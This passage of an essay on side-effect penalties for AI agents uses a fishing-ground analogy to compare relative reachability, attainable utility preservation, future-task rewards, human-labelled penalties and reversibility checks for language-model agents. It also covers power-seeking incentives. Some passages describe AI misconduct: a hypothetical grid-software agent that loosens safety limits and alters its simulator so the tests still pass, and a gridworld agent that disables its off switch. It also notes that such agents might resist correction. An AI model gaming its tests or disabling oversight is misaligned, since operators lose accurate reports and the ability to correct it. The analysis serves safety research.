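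### How strong is the incentive?

Tarsney defends a limited version of the argument. If an extra resource would let an agent do better at any goal it might have, and the agent gives up nothing by taking it, then almost every agent that maximizes expected utility and isn't indifferent among all outcomes will take it. Such an agent will also accept some risk to get the resource. For example, if more computing power would raise its chance of success from 60% to 70%, trying to get it is worthwhile as long as the risk of ruining everything in the attempt is below one in seven (0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6).

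The prediction may fail when choices involve trade-offs, as most real ones do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows the expected utility for two kinds of agent.

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome three times as likely |
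|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection against the worst outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the best one. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that, unless we know more about an agent's goals, no ranking of situations by power can predict its choice between every pair. Such predictions are more reliable for an agent with a good chance of nearly absolute power, because that much power would let it achieve almost any outcome it wanted.

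Even an agent that wants resources may not want them enough to do much harm. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which often seek power without destroying all their rivals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to Gallow with an argument that doesn't assume any distribution of goals, but concedes that we can't make a prediction from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

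If an AI system has only a weak incentive to take the resources people value most, the covariance between what it takes and what people value is positive but small, and people lose only slightly more than they would if it took resources at random.

### Catastrophe without a correlation

A capable optimizer can do enormous damage even if it doesn't tend to target valuable things. Marklund and colleagues show this with a model in which an agent maximizes a proxy for the designer's real preferences over outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. In the first baseline, an agent acts without any information about the world or what people want. A robot like this would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a highly capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal, which may leave the world unrecognizable.

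They prove a lower bound on how much information the proxy must contain about people's preferences to stay above that threshold:

information in bits ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is a capable agent's highest chance of bringing about any single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as good outcomes become rarer. Roughly, the designer has to identify many acceptable outcomes because the agent probably can't reach any particular one. If p is one in a million, the designer has to identify about a million acceptable outcomes.

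The result depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the score for an arbitrary goal, plus an allowance for how much it varies, is one millionth. D is then about 9 bits. If p is one in a billion, the bound is about 9 billion bits, or roughly a gigabyte, which is manageable. But for a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. No designer could supply that much data. The theorem gives the formula for the bound but doesn't establish which of these cases is closer to reality.

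The theorem assumes that people's preferences for different outcomes are independent of each other and unrelated to what the agent can achieve. This resembles the null case for fish, in which take is unrelated to value. We therefore can't use the model to predict whether the most valuable things would be lost first. But it shows that a catastrophe doesn't require a positive covariance between take and value, because an optimizer that changes almost everything will destroy most of what people value.

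Marklund and colleagues also describe a harm that has little to do with gathering resources. A coding agent manages the software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Those limits are very valuable to people, but the agent loosens them because they lower its score, and it would do the same to a useless rule that had that effect.

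### Which kilowatt-hours would it take?

Instrumental convergence is mainly about which kinds of resource an AI system will seek. It suggests that a system will seek electricity more than old photographs, so it is relevant to the across-features claim. It gives less support to the within-feature claim, because units of electricity are largely interchangeable. A data centre gains no more from a kilowatt-hour that would have kept a hospital ward running than from one that would have lit an empty car park.

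Suppose people would pay 1 each for eight units of electricity and 6 each for another two, so all ten are worth 20. An AI system needs two units.

| How the system gets two units | What people lose |
|---|---|
| Outbids the people who value them least | 2 |
| Takes two at random without paying | 4 on average |
| Takes the two most valuable | 12 |

Prices make the covariance negative here, just as the cost of reaching remote forest protected some of its carbon. Prices protect people only if they can pay for what they need, and a poor household may value electricity highly and still be outbid. A system that takes electricity without paying removes this protection, but that alone only makes the covariance zero. The last row requires a further reason, such as the hospital's supply being easier to reach.

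Access rights are more like fish. An administrator's password can open every account in a company, while a guest's opens almost nothing. That access makes the administrator's password both more valuable to the company and more useful to an AI system, so a system that could take only a few passwords would gain most by taking the most valuable ones. But companies usually guard those best, which makes them harder to take.

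### Things people value for themselves

The argument applies to things that people value as *means* to something else. People also value some things as *ends*, for their own sake. Someone may love a valley or a friend even if neither is useful for anything. An AI system has no general reason to want things that people value in this way.

A fish's size affects both its value to the fleet and its value to the stock. The link is even closer for electricity and passwords, because the usefulness that people value in them also gives AI systems reason to take them. A landscape may have no such link, because the flatness that makes land suitable for a data centre need not make it beautiful.

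Suppose an AI system is choosing 20 of 100 hectares to build on. Of the 100, 20 are flat, with a practical value of 6 per hectare, and 80 are steep, with a practical value of 1. Half of each kind is beautiful. If the system takes the flat land, people lose 60% of the land's practical value but only 20% of the beautiful hectares, the same share they would lose on average if it chose at random. If only 2 of the 50 beautiful hectares were flat, they would lose 4% of the beautiful land, and if 20 of the 50 were flat, they would lose 40%.

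As with the size of fish, whether value and take must have a positive covariance depends on how closely usefulness is correlated with each. If people value something as a means, its usefulness has a correlation with value close to 1, so even a modest correlation with take guarantees a positive covariance. But usefulness may be uncorrelated with value for things people value only as ends, and then even a perfect correlation with take doesn't guarantee that value and take have a positive covariance.

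Things that people value as ends can still suffer because they need resources that have other uses. Friendships, for example, need time. One of Turner's scenarios, which he considers too specific to come true in detail, has thousands of narrow AI systems competing for people's attention, as Facebook does now. These systems would have no use for friendships but would compete for the hours that friends spend together. The friendships that need the most time might suffer first, and those aren't always the ones people value most.

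## What do side-effect measures register when the best units are lost?

If an AI system has reason to take what people value most, a side-effect measure can discourage this only if its score rises with the value of what people lose. We can test whether a measure's score does so with the earlier example of a fishing ground that holds 80 small fish worth 1 each and 20 large fish worth 6 each. The even catch (16 small, 4 large) removes a value of 40, the targeted catch (10 of each) removes 70, and the reverse catch (20 small) removes 20.

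We can score each catch with the main measures researchers have proposed. The baseline is inaction, in which the boat stays in port and all 100 fish stay in the water. The fish scores in this section are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

The simplest measure counts the units that differ from the baseline. It gives all three catches a score of 20.

### Relative reachability

Counting changes also treats a vase that somebody has moved like one that somebody has smashed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure that depends on how hard a change is to undo. *Relative reachability* scores how many states of the world the agent has made harder or impossible to reach. If chance plays no part, the reachability of state y from state x is

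R(x; y) = γ^N,

where N is the number of steps on the fastest route and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If there is no route, R is zero. The measure is the average loss of reachability over all states s:

d = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

With γ at 0.95, a state that now takes one step to restore loses 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 of its reachability, and a state that takes ten steps loses 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40. Suppose each step is one year, and a small fish takes one year to replace and a large one ten. The full list of states is usually far too long to use, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest choosing a representative set. We can use 100 states, one for each fish, in which that fish or an equal replacement is present. The even catch reduces total reachability by 16 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.40 = 2.4, the targeted catch by 4.5 and the reverse catch by 1.0.

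The measure therefore ranks the catches correctly, but only because the valuable fish take longer to replace. A large fish that lays no eggs would count as much as the best breeder. With the discount γ set to 1, the measure doesn't count any loss the stock can eventually recover from, so all three catches score zero.

If the fish are never replaced, the result depends on how the designer describes the state. Suppose the designer records only the number of small fish and the number of large fish. There are 81 × 21 = 1,701 possible combinations, and with γ at 1 the boat can reach all of them by catching fish. After the even catch it can reach only 65 × 17 = 1,105, a loss of 35%. The loss is 54% after the targeted catch and 25% after the reverse catch. The order is right again, this time because the valuable fish are rare. Catching ten fish removes half of the large ones but only an eighth of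 the small ones. The scores would be the same if the rare fish were the less valuable ones. If the designer instead lists every fish individually, losing any 20 fish rules out the same number of combinations, so all three catches get the same score.

All these versions give every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues recognize that people often care much more about some states than others. They suggest adding a weight for each state, which an agent could learn from human feedback.

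### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) scores how far an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals. It comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, who showed that relative reachability is a special case of it. In a later version of the formula, the penalty for action a is

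penalty = average over goals i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|,

where Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the agent could get on goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(nothing) is the most it could get after doing nothing.

Suppose the boat has three auxiliary goals: boat speed, the number of fish in the water, and egg output. The attainable reward equals the number of fish for the second goal and their total value for the third. Every catch leaves boat speed unchanged and lowers the number of fish by 20. Egg output falls by 40 after the even catch, 70 after the targeted catch and 20 after the reverse catch. Averaged over the three goals, the penalties are 20, 30 and 13.3. Without the egg goal, the average penalty is 10 for all three catches.

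The size of these gaps depends on the units used to measure each goal. If we express every loss as a percentage of the unfished level, the penalties become 13.3, 18.3 and 10, so the targeted catch looks less unusual. The 2019 version divides the total penalty by the total attainable reward, but this does not determine how much each goal should count.

Random goals, which Turner and colleagues used in their first experiments, may not account for eggs if the designer forgets them. If each random goal gives each fish a weight between 0 and 1, regardless of its real value, then any 20 fish have an average total weight of 10. With enough goals, all three catches therefore score about the same.

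However, an agent that understands breeding may register the eggs indirectly. Suppose each unit of value produces 0.1 young fish by next year, and the goal is to have many fish then. If the boat stays in port, there will be 100 + 20 = 120 fish. There will be 96 after the even catch, 93 after the targeted catch and 98 after the reverse catch, so the losses are 24, 27 and 22. These losses rank the catches in the right order, even though the goal doesn't include eggs. AUP can register things that are valuable as means to other goals if the agent's predictions include how those things affect the goals, but it has no similar way to register the value of a fish that somebody simply finds beautiful.

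AUP also penalizes gains, so adding ten small and ten large fish would score 30, the same as removing them. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that disables its off switch keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, and a penalty on losses alone would not cover that.

### Keeping future tasks possible

Side effects matter partly because people may want something else done later in the same place. If a robot breaks a vase today, nobody can put flowers in it tomorrow. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, therefore reward an agent for leaving future tasks possible. In a world without chance, the extra reward is proportional to

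Σ F(i) × γ^max(n, n′).

F(i) is the probability that people will want task i, n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from the present state, and n′ is the number from the baseline state. Taking the larger of n and n′ means the agent earns nothing for preserving a task that would have been impossible anyway. Without this rule, the agent might, for example, take food from somebody who is about to eat it. In such a world the reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

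In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues treat every possible goal state as equally likely. Suppose a future order could be for 1 to 20 large fish or for 1 to 80 small ones, which gives 100 possible orders. Each catch makes 20 of these orders impossible, so the three catches score the same if all orders are equally likely. If each order for large fish is six times as likely as each order for small fish, the catches rule out 20%, 35% and 10% of the orders, weighted by likelihood. These percentages equal the shares of value the catches remove.

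That agreement is unsurprising, since we chose the weights to match the values. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning F from human feedback, which could supply such weights. But how often people need something is only a rough guide to its value. A fire extinguisher may go unused for years, so a measure based on likely tasks would give it little weight unless the designer also accounted for the stakes.

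### Asking people what counts as damage

Another option is to learn the penalty from human judgements. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a robot that asks people to judge its actions in selected states, for example by approving them, correcting them or choosing the safer of two. The system uses the answers to label actions as having no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. A classifier then predicts labels in states that nobody has judged, and each label has a penalty.

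If people label the loss of a small fish mild, with a penalty of 1, and the loss of a large one severe, with a penalty of 3, the catches score 28, 40 and 20. The order is right, but the gaps are too small because the labels are coarse. A fish worth 60 would get the same severe label as one worth 6. And if the judges don't know that large females lay more eggs, they may label every loss mild, so that the penalty depends only on the number of fish lost.

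Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, add that feedback is often expensive, and that how fast an agent learns from it depends on how it represents the world. They propose that people also make small changes to the agent's surroundings, much as an owner might put a good vase on a high shelf.

Since the measures use different units, the table gives each score relative to the score for the even catch.

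| Measure | Targeted catch | Reverse catch |
|---|---|---|
| Value actually lost | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Number of fish changed | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, large fish slow to replace | 1.88 | 0.42 |
| Relative reachability, no replacement, numbers of each kind | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| AUP with the egg goal | 1.50 | 0.67 |
| AUP without the egg goal | 1 | 1 |
| Future tasks, all orders equally likely | 1 | 1 |
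| Future tasks, orders weighted by value | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| Human labels | 1.43 | 0.71 |

### What happened in gridworlds

Researchers have mostly tested these measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves between squares. In a gridworld that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2018, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer path pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. Neither path lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box.

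An older measure scores only how hard it is to return to the baseline state. It gives both paths the maximum penalty, and for the same reason it gives one broken vase the same score as a hundred. Agents trained with it pushed the box into the corner, while agents trained with relative reachability or AUP took the longer path.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability in five gridworlds, which included a crate, a person pacing back and forth, and an off switch. AUP produced the best outcome in all five and relative reachability in three. They attribute the difference to the choice of baseline and to the fact that relative reachability penalizes only losses, so the result isn't evidence that random goals are a better basis for a measure than states. In the crate world, five random goals were enough to make the agent careful, although none of them involved protecting the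 crate. They take this as a sign that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes along with the ability to achieve many others.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task method in a harder puzzle, where the agent collects coins and boxes stand in the way. The coins disappear when collected, so the agent can't avoid irreversible actions. With two boxes, an agent without a penalty and an agent rewarded for being able to return to the start both ruined the position of both boxes. An agent with exact future-task rewards ruined neither. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An agent using a neural network to approximate it left about one box in a ruined position on average, compared with all three for an agent without a penalty.

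### A larger test: SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a bigger and less predictable test world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, and passing too close to them can set off changes that spread. The benchmark measures side effects by how much the final positions of the green cells differ from what they would have been without the agent.

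In one type of level that bears directly on the within-feature claim, the agent has to reach an exit past two kinds of pattern. Yellow patterns are chaotic and soon grow back after a disturbance, while green patterns are fragile and do not. The green patterns are far easier to walk through, so an agent whose only goal is to reach the exit destroys the ones that can't recover. If we value patterns by how hard they are to replace, the take-value covariance is positive because the more valuable patterns are easier to cross.

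Wainwright and Eckersley tried penalizing agents for every cell that differed from its starting value, whatever its colour. In these levels, even mild penalties almost stopped agents from finding the exit, without making them any safer. In levels where new cells appear at random, the penalty gave agents a reason to destroy the new growth, because doing so brought the grid closer to its starting state. The penalty worked better in levels without random growth, but agents still did a lot of damage.

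*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal that nobody had designed. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which the auxiliary goal was to make high. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, and the rest of its training learning the real task under the AUP penalty. The table compares it with an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

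| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns amid random growth | 39% | 11% higher |

Agents penalized for changing cells caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in two of the three tasks without random growth, but they earned less reward. In tasks with random growth, they usually earned none. Turner and colleagues suspect that a single goal was enough because destroying patterns lowers the attainable reward on a wide range of goals.

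These results are encouraging for reducing damage overall, but they provide little evidence about which units an agent spares. The SafeLife score weights every green cell equally, and the four tasks did not include the levels with a choice between fragile and robust patterns. The gridworlds usually had only one thing to break. A direct test would place a cheap vase and a precious one in a room where the agent had to knock over one of them.

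### An agent that will learn its real objective later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, ask why an agent should keep other goals achievable. In their model, the agent at first knows only how likely each possible objective is to be the correct one, and the designer later tells it which one is. They prove that the best behaviour before the designer does so balances the reward the agent expects now, averaged over the possible objectives, against its ability to do well later at whichever objective turns out to be correct.

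The result takes a simple form if the designer reveals the objective with the same probability p at every step. The agent should then act as if its reward in state s were

(1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × V(s).

R̄(s) is the average reward in that state over the possible objectives, and V(s) is the average of the best reward attainable from there. The agent also discounts the future more steeply, since it may not have to wait long. V is closely related to the "power" in the power-seeking theorem, and the researchers warn that an agent with this incentive might also resist correction.

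Suppose the boat must catch 20 fish today, and a small fish sells for 1 and a large one for 3. The owner wants the money, and will announce tomorrow whether the number of fish left or the egg output also matters. Taking a large fish instead of a small one earns 2 more today, leaves the same number of fish and reduces egg output by 5 units. The boat should therefore take large fish if the probability that egg output matters is below 40%, and small fish if it is above.

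The value of an omitted thing therefore has to enter through the agent's uncertainty. If the designer assigns zero probability to eggs mattering, the agent has no reason to spare the best breeders. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers will find it hard to specify the probabilities. They see existing measures as producing behaviour that doesn't depend much on these probabilities, but they have not proved that AUP or any other existing method solves their problem.

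The researchers checked how AUP performs by this standard. In two gridworlds, they let agents act for ten steps and then gave them one of 1,000 random objectives. In the crate world, the AUP agent scored higher than an ordinary agent on 78% of the objectives. In the world with the pacing person, it scored higher on only 49%, and the researchers are unsure why the results differ. In both worlds, the AUP agent did far better on the objective its designers had in mind and only slightly worse on the opposite objective.

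### Would they notice fish that grow more slowly?

Suppose the numbers of small and large fish recover after years of heavy fishing, but the survivors carry genes for slower growth and lay fewer eggs. If the agent's state description contains only these two numbers, the present state is identical to the baseline, and every measure that compares states gives a score of zero. Adding an egg goal to AUP doesn't help, because the agent estimates attainable egg output from the same description.

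If the description includes growth, the measures respond very differently. Counting changed units could score 100, because every fish differs from what it would have been, but a shift of a millimetre would score the same as one of ten centimetres. Relative reachability would register a large loss: if recovery takes 30 to 80 years, the original state loses between 79% and 98% of its reachability at a yearly discount of 0.95. If egg output falls by a third, as it did in the zebrafish line that had lost its largest members, and the number of fish stays the same, the AUP penalty with the same three goals as before is about 22, slightly more than for the even catch. A future-task measure would register the change if it included tasks such as landing a 12-kilogram cod.

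Human judges might not notice the loss. Someone who looks at one catch can't tell that the next generation will grow more slowly. Even biologists needed decades of samples to detect such trends. A penalty learned from people's labels is unlikely to cover harm that people haven't recognized.

AUP and relative reachability can also miss delayed effects, because they often compare each action with doing nothing for just that step. In the off-switch gridworld, an agent that learned by trial and error and looked only one step ahead disabled the switch, because most of the effect on its abilities came later. With the discount factor used in that experiment, a goal of staying switched on would have produced a penalty of 1 instead of about 250. Turner and colleagues got the right behaviour by predicting nine steps ahead. For a fish with a generation time of eight years, nine yearly steps would cover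 little more than one generation.

Looking further ahead doesn't remove the problem entirely. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to open a door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A measure that predicts this penalizes the agent when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, a fleet that has already shifted the genes of a stock would have no reason to help it recover, because each new comparison starts from the slower-growing fish.

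The gradual pace is less of a problem by itself, because if each year's shift adds a small penalty, the total is large after 50 years. But a yearly shift can be too small to distinguish from noise. In SafeLife, two runs without an agent differ by about 10% of the number of randomly changing cells, whereas models of heavy fishing predict that traits evolve by about 0.25% a year.

### From gridworlds to language-model agents

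A language-model agent can send emails, edit files and book flights, and nobody can list all the states it might reach, so recent work replaces exact calculations with judgements about actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the closest descendant of AUP, in which several smaller language models score each action that a stronger model proposes. The penalty is the sum of |qⱼ(a) − qⱼ(a₀)| over the smaller models, where qⱼ(a) is model j's score for action a and a₀ is a cautious default action. In text-based adventure games, where each smaller model checked for a different ethical problem, the method substantially reduced violations while largely preserving the stronger model's reward.

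This penalty can register value if one of the scorers rates it. A scorer that rates how important a file is would do for files what the egg goal does for fish. Like AUP, the penalty uses absolute differences, so if a scorer gives the default action 5 out of 10, actions that score 2 and 8 incur the same penalty.

Other systems check only whether an action can be undone. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) had people record, for each tool, which other tool reverses its effects and how completely. An exact reversal scores close to 1, partial compensation such as a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an irreversible action scores 0. A series of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the system blocks anything below 0.8. In simulated customer service with six models and three kinds of business, the system raised average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. It helped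 four of the six models with airline bookings but often made the stronger models worse. Kang and colleagues point out that task reward doesn't directly measure how much harm the system prevented.

Because only the weakest step counts, deleting one file without a backup and deleting a hundred both score 0. If catching fish were scored like deleting these files, all three catches would get the same score, as they did under the older reachability measure. The penalty for partial losses also depends on the type of loss, so a cancellation fee counts the same whatever the booking was worth to the customer.

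Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, label each tool by whether it computes something, reads data, makes a correctable change or makes an irreversible one. Sending an email is irreversible because the recipients may already have read it. Because the label applies to the tool as a whole, deleting a duplicate calendar entry counts the same as deleting the only record of a court date. But the agent has to ask before it uses a tool labelled irreversible, which gives the user a chance to consider the value of what would be lost, which the label doesn't record. Small models trained this way learned to ask about familiar tools, but the habit carried over only partly to tools they had not seen.

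*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes by how hard they are to undo: those with nothing to undo, those that can be reversed exactly, those that can only be compensated for at some loss, and those with no remedy. If 90% of the actions a task requires are in the first two classes, an agent that takes 50 actions should expect at least five to be in the last two. This count doesn't reflect how much each action matters, and one of the five could matter more than the other four together. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the details of a tool call as well as the tool's identity, without relying on a language model. In principle, it could label the deletion of two files differently even if the same tool deletes both. People still have to write and review the records behind the labels, so somebody has to know which file matters.

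## What would an optimizer do under an impact penalty or budget?

A boat that pays a fixed charge for every fish it kills will kill fewer fish, but it will give up the least profitable ones first. If the most profitable fish are also the best breeders, then the best breeders will make up a larger share of the remaining catch. So to predict the damage an agent will do, we need to know how it will trade off its side-effect score against its task, as well as what the side-effect measure counts.

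### Gain per unit of measured impact

Let g be what the agent gains by taking a unit, and m the impact that the measure records for it. Under a penalty with weight λ, the agent maximizes the sum of g − λm over the units it takes. If the units don't affect each other, it takes a unit whenever

g > λm.

An agent with a budget instead maximizes its total gain while keeping the sum of m within a limit. Apart from rounding, it does best by taking units in order of g/m, starting with the highest, until the budget runs out. This rule follows from the definitions above, not from the side-effects literature, and the numbers below are illustrative.

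The fishing ground has 80 small fish, each worth 1 to the stock, and 20 large fish, each worth 6. If a small fish yields 1 to the boat and a large one yields 5, a boat facing no penalty takes every fish.

| Penalty weight λ | Every fish counts as 1 | Each fish counts as its value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes all fish, loss of 200 | Takes all fish, loss of 200 |
| 0.9 | Takes all fish, loss of 200 | Takes the 80 small fish, loss of 80 |
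| 3 | Takes the 20 large fish, loss of 120 | Takes nothing |
| 6 | Takes nothing | Takes nothing |

If the penalty counts every fish as 1, a weight of 3 cuts the loss from 200 to 120. But the boat now takes only the fish that matter most, and a random catch of the same size, 20 fish, would have reduced the loss to 40. The covariance between take and value rises from zero, when the boat took everything, to 0.8. No weight would make this boat take the small fish and spare the large ones. Under a budget of 10 fish, the boat also takes only large ones, destroying a value of 60. The counterpart in fisheries is high-grading, where the quota price acts as the penalty weight λ.

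The boat's preference comes from differences in gain between the fish, which a flat penalty exaggerates. This is harmful when the more valuable fish yield more gain, but helpful when they yield less. For example, if the large fish were so hard to catch that they yielded only 0.5 each, a penalty of 0.8 per fish would make the boat spare them and take the small ones.

A penalty can even increase the total damage if the task has a fixed target. Suppose the boat needs a yield of 50. If it takes fish as they come, it needs about 28, worth about 56 to the stock. Under a penalty on the number of fish, it takes 10 large ones, worth 60. The loss is only slightly greater because a large fish is worth little more to the stock than the five small fish that would provide the same yield. If each large fish were worth 50, the penalty would raise the loss from about 300 to 500. The chemical plant that Lindner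 and colleagues describe has the same problem, because the reaction with the least waste by mass may produce the most toxic waste.

### Setting the weight

Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does what they want. This works poorly in the fish example. If every fish counts as 1, the boat does nothing until λ drops below 5, and then it catches only large fish. A designer who stops lowering λ once the boat starts fishing will end up with a boat that catches only the best breeders.

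Counting fish by value has a different drawback, which is that λ is hard to tune. The boat takes only small fish when λ is between about 0.83 and 1. If a designer lowers λ from 1.1 to 0.8 in one step, the boat goes from catching nothing to emptying the fishing ground. Lindner and colleagues warn that tuning can jump from inaction to unsafe behaviour in this way, and cite Armstrong and Levinstein's earlier point that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely.

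Overman and Bayati let the weight adjust itself. After each action, their system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α),

where α is the loss rate the user will accept and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05, one fully harmful action raises λ by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. The long-run average loss then stays at or below 5%, provided that a high enough λ eventually stops the harm.

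This removes much of the guesswork, but someone still has to define the loss and observe it soon after the action. If the loss is 1 for any deleted file, the system controls only how often the agent deletes files, so the 5% of actions that do harm could be the ones that delete the most important files. The system also can't respond in time to damage that takes decades to appear, such as slower growth in a fish stock.

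### Choosing the baseline

The measured impact also depends on the baseline, and each of the usual choices can give an agent a reason to do something unwanted.

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. A penalty measured from this baseline counts every later change against the agent, whoever caused it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant, where a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal equally fast with or without touching the dish, and with no penalty it usually left the dish alone. When the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility measured from the starting state, the agent took the sushi off the belt, because letting the customer eat it would have counted as an irreversible change. A fishing agent under such a penalty would have a reason to stop other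 boats from fishing.

The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Other boats' catches appear in both the baseline and the actual world, so the agent isn't penalized for them. But the agent may undo its own good work, which is known as *offsetting*. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. An agent with no penalty almost always did this and left the vase safe. Under the discounted version of relative reachability, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. In both tests, a penalty with a badly chosen baseline led to worse results than no penalty.

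The *stepwise inaction baseline* avoids both failures. It compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it later. Current work on language-model agents uses similar comparisons. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having side effects if it causes a change, such as to payment records or databases, that doing nothing would not cause and that the agent can't freely and immediately reverse.

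However, some offsetting is desirable, such as closing a door before the wind knocks over a vase. Lindner and colleagues propose that an agent should be free to undo the effects of steps towards its goal, like the open door, but not the consequences of the goal itself, like the rescued vase. The designer would need a causal model that separates the two. They consider this an open problem for tasks that have no single goal state.

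Doing nothing isn't always safe. If an AI system that controls a fish farm's oxygen pumps does nothing, all the fish die. A measure that counts only losses relative to inaction would then give a score of zero to an action that kills half of them. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline, though designing one can take a lot of time and isn't always feasible.

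Finally, small actions can have large and unpredictable effects. Catching one fish changes which of the others meet and spawn, so after a few years most of the young fish may be different individuals from those in the baseline. A very detailed measure would register a huge impact from almost any catch, so the agent would stay in port. A coarser description, such as the number of fish of each size, reduces this problem but hides any difference between the best breeder and other fish of her size. Lindner and colleagues also mention comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two specific histories, which would average out changes that don't come from the agent. To their knowledge, nobody had yet turned this into a working method.

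### When a depleted stock becomes the standard

All three baselines ignore damage done before the agent was switched on. Fishery biologists have a similar problem, which Daniel Pauly called *shifting baseline syndrome* in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995). Each generation tends to treat the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal and to measure later losses from there, so a depleted stock gradually becomes the standard.

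Successive AI agents could do the same. Suppose a company replaces its agent every year, and each new agent measures its impact from the state it finds. If each one removes 5% of what remains of a resource that doesn't regrow, about 60% is left after ten years, though no agent measured a loss of more than 5%.

The inaction baseline can account for some of this history if the resource would recover by itself. Suppose earlier fishing has cut the value of a stock from 200 to 130, and it would return to 200 within ten years without fishing. An agent that keeps the stock at 130 has a measured impact of zero against the starting state but 70 against inaction. But according to *Substantial loss of trawlable biomass and lack of recovery in a marine ecosystem*, the biomass and body size of fish have kept declining in some marine communities despite less fishing and even some bans. If a stock wouldn't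 recover, the inaction baseline stays low too.

Asking people for a better standard may not help, because their expectations can also shift. *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* cites a study of Italian fishers in which the youngest generation regarded over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest did. Other studies found almost no difference between generations, and older people may misremember the past. But a penalty learned from the youngest fishers would probably put little or no weight on losing species they had never known to be common. Where historical surveys, old catch records and anecdotes exist, they can supply an earlier standard.

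### Counting value instead of units

The most direct remedy is to make m reflect what people would lose. The table shows three budgets for the fishing boat.

| What the budget counts | Limit | Catch | Yield | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10 | 10 large fish | 50 | 60 |
| Yield | 50 | Any mix | 50 | 50 to 60 |
| Value to the stock | 60 | 60 small fish | 60 | 60 |

For the same loss, the budget on value allows a higher yield than the budget on the number of fish. It also caps the loss whatever the crew prefers, but the designer has to know what each fish is worth.

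A budget that counts yield needs much less information, because yield is already in the agent's objective. It makes g/m the same for every fish, so the boat no longer has a reason to prefer large ones, though it has no reason to spare them either. *Value-based ITQ's*, by the economist Matthew Turner (1995; not the Turner who proposed AUP), shows that fishing quotas that count the market value of the catch give crews no incentive to high-grade. Such quotas are probably harder to administer than quotas by weight, but may be simpler than adding taxes or separate quotas for each size. Counting yield works only with a budget, because under a penalty proportional to yield, the boat takes everything when λ is below 1 and nothing when it is above.

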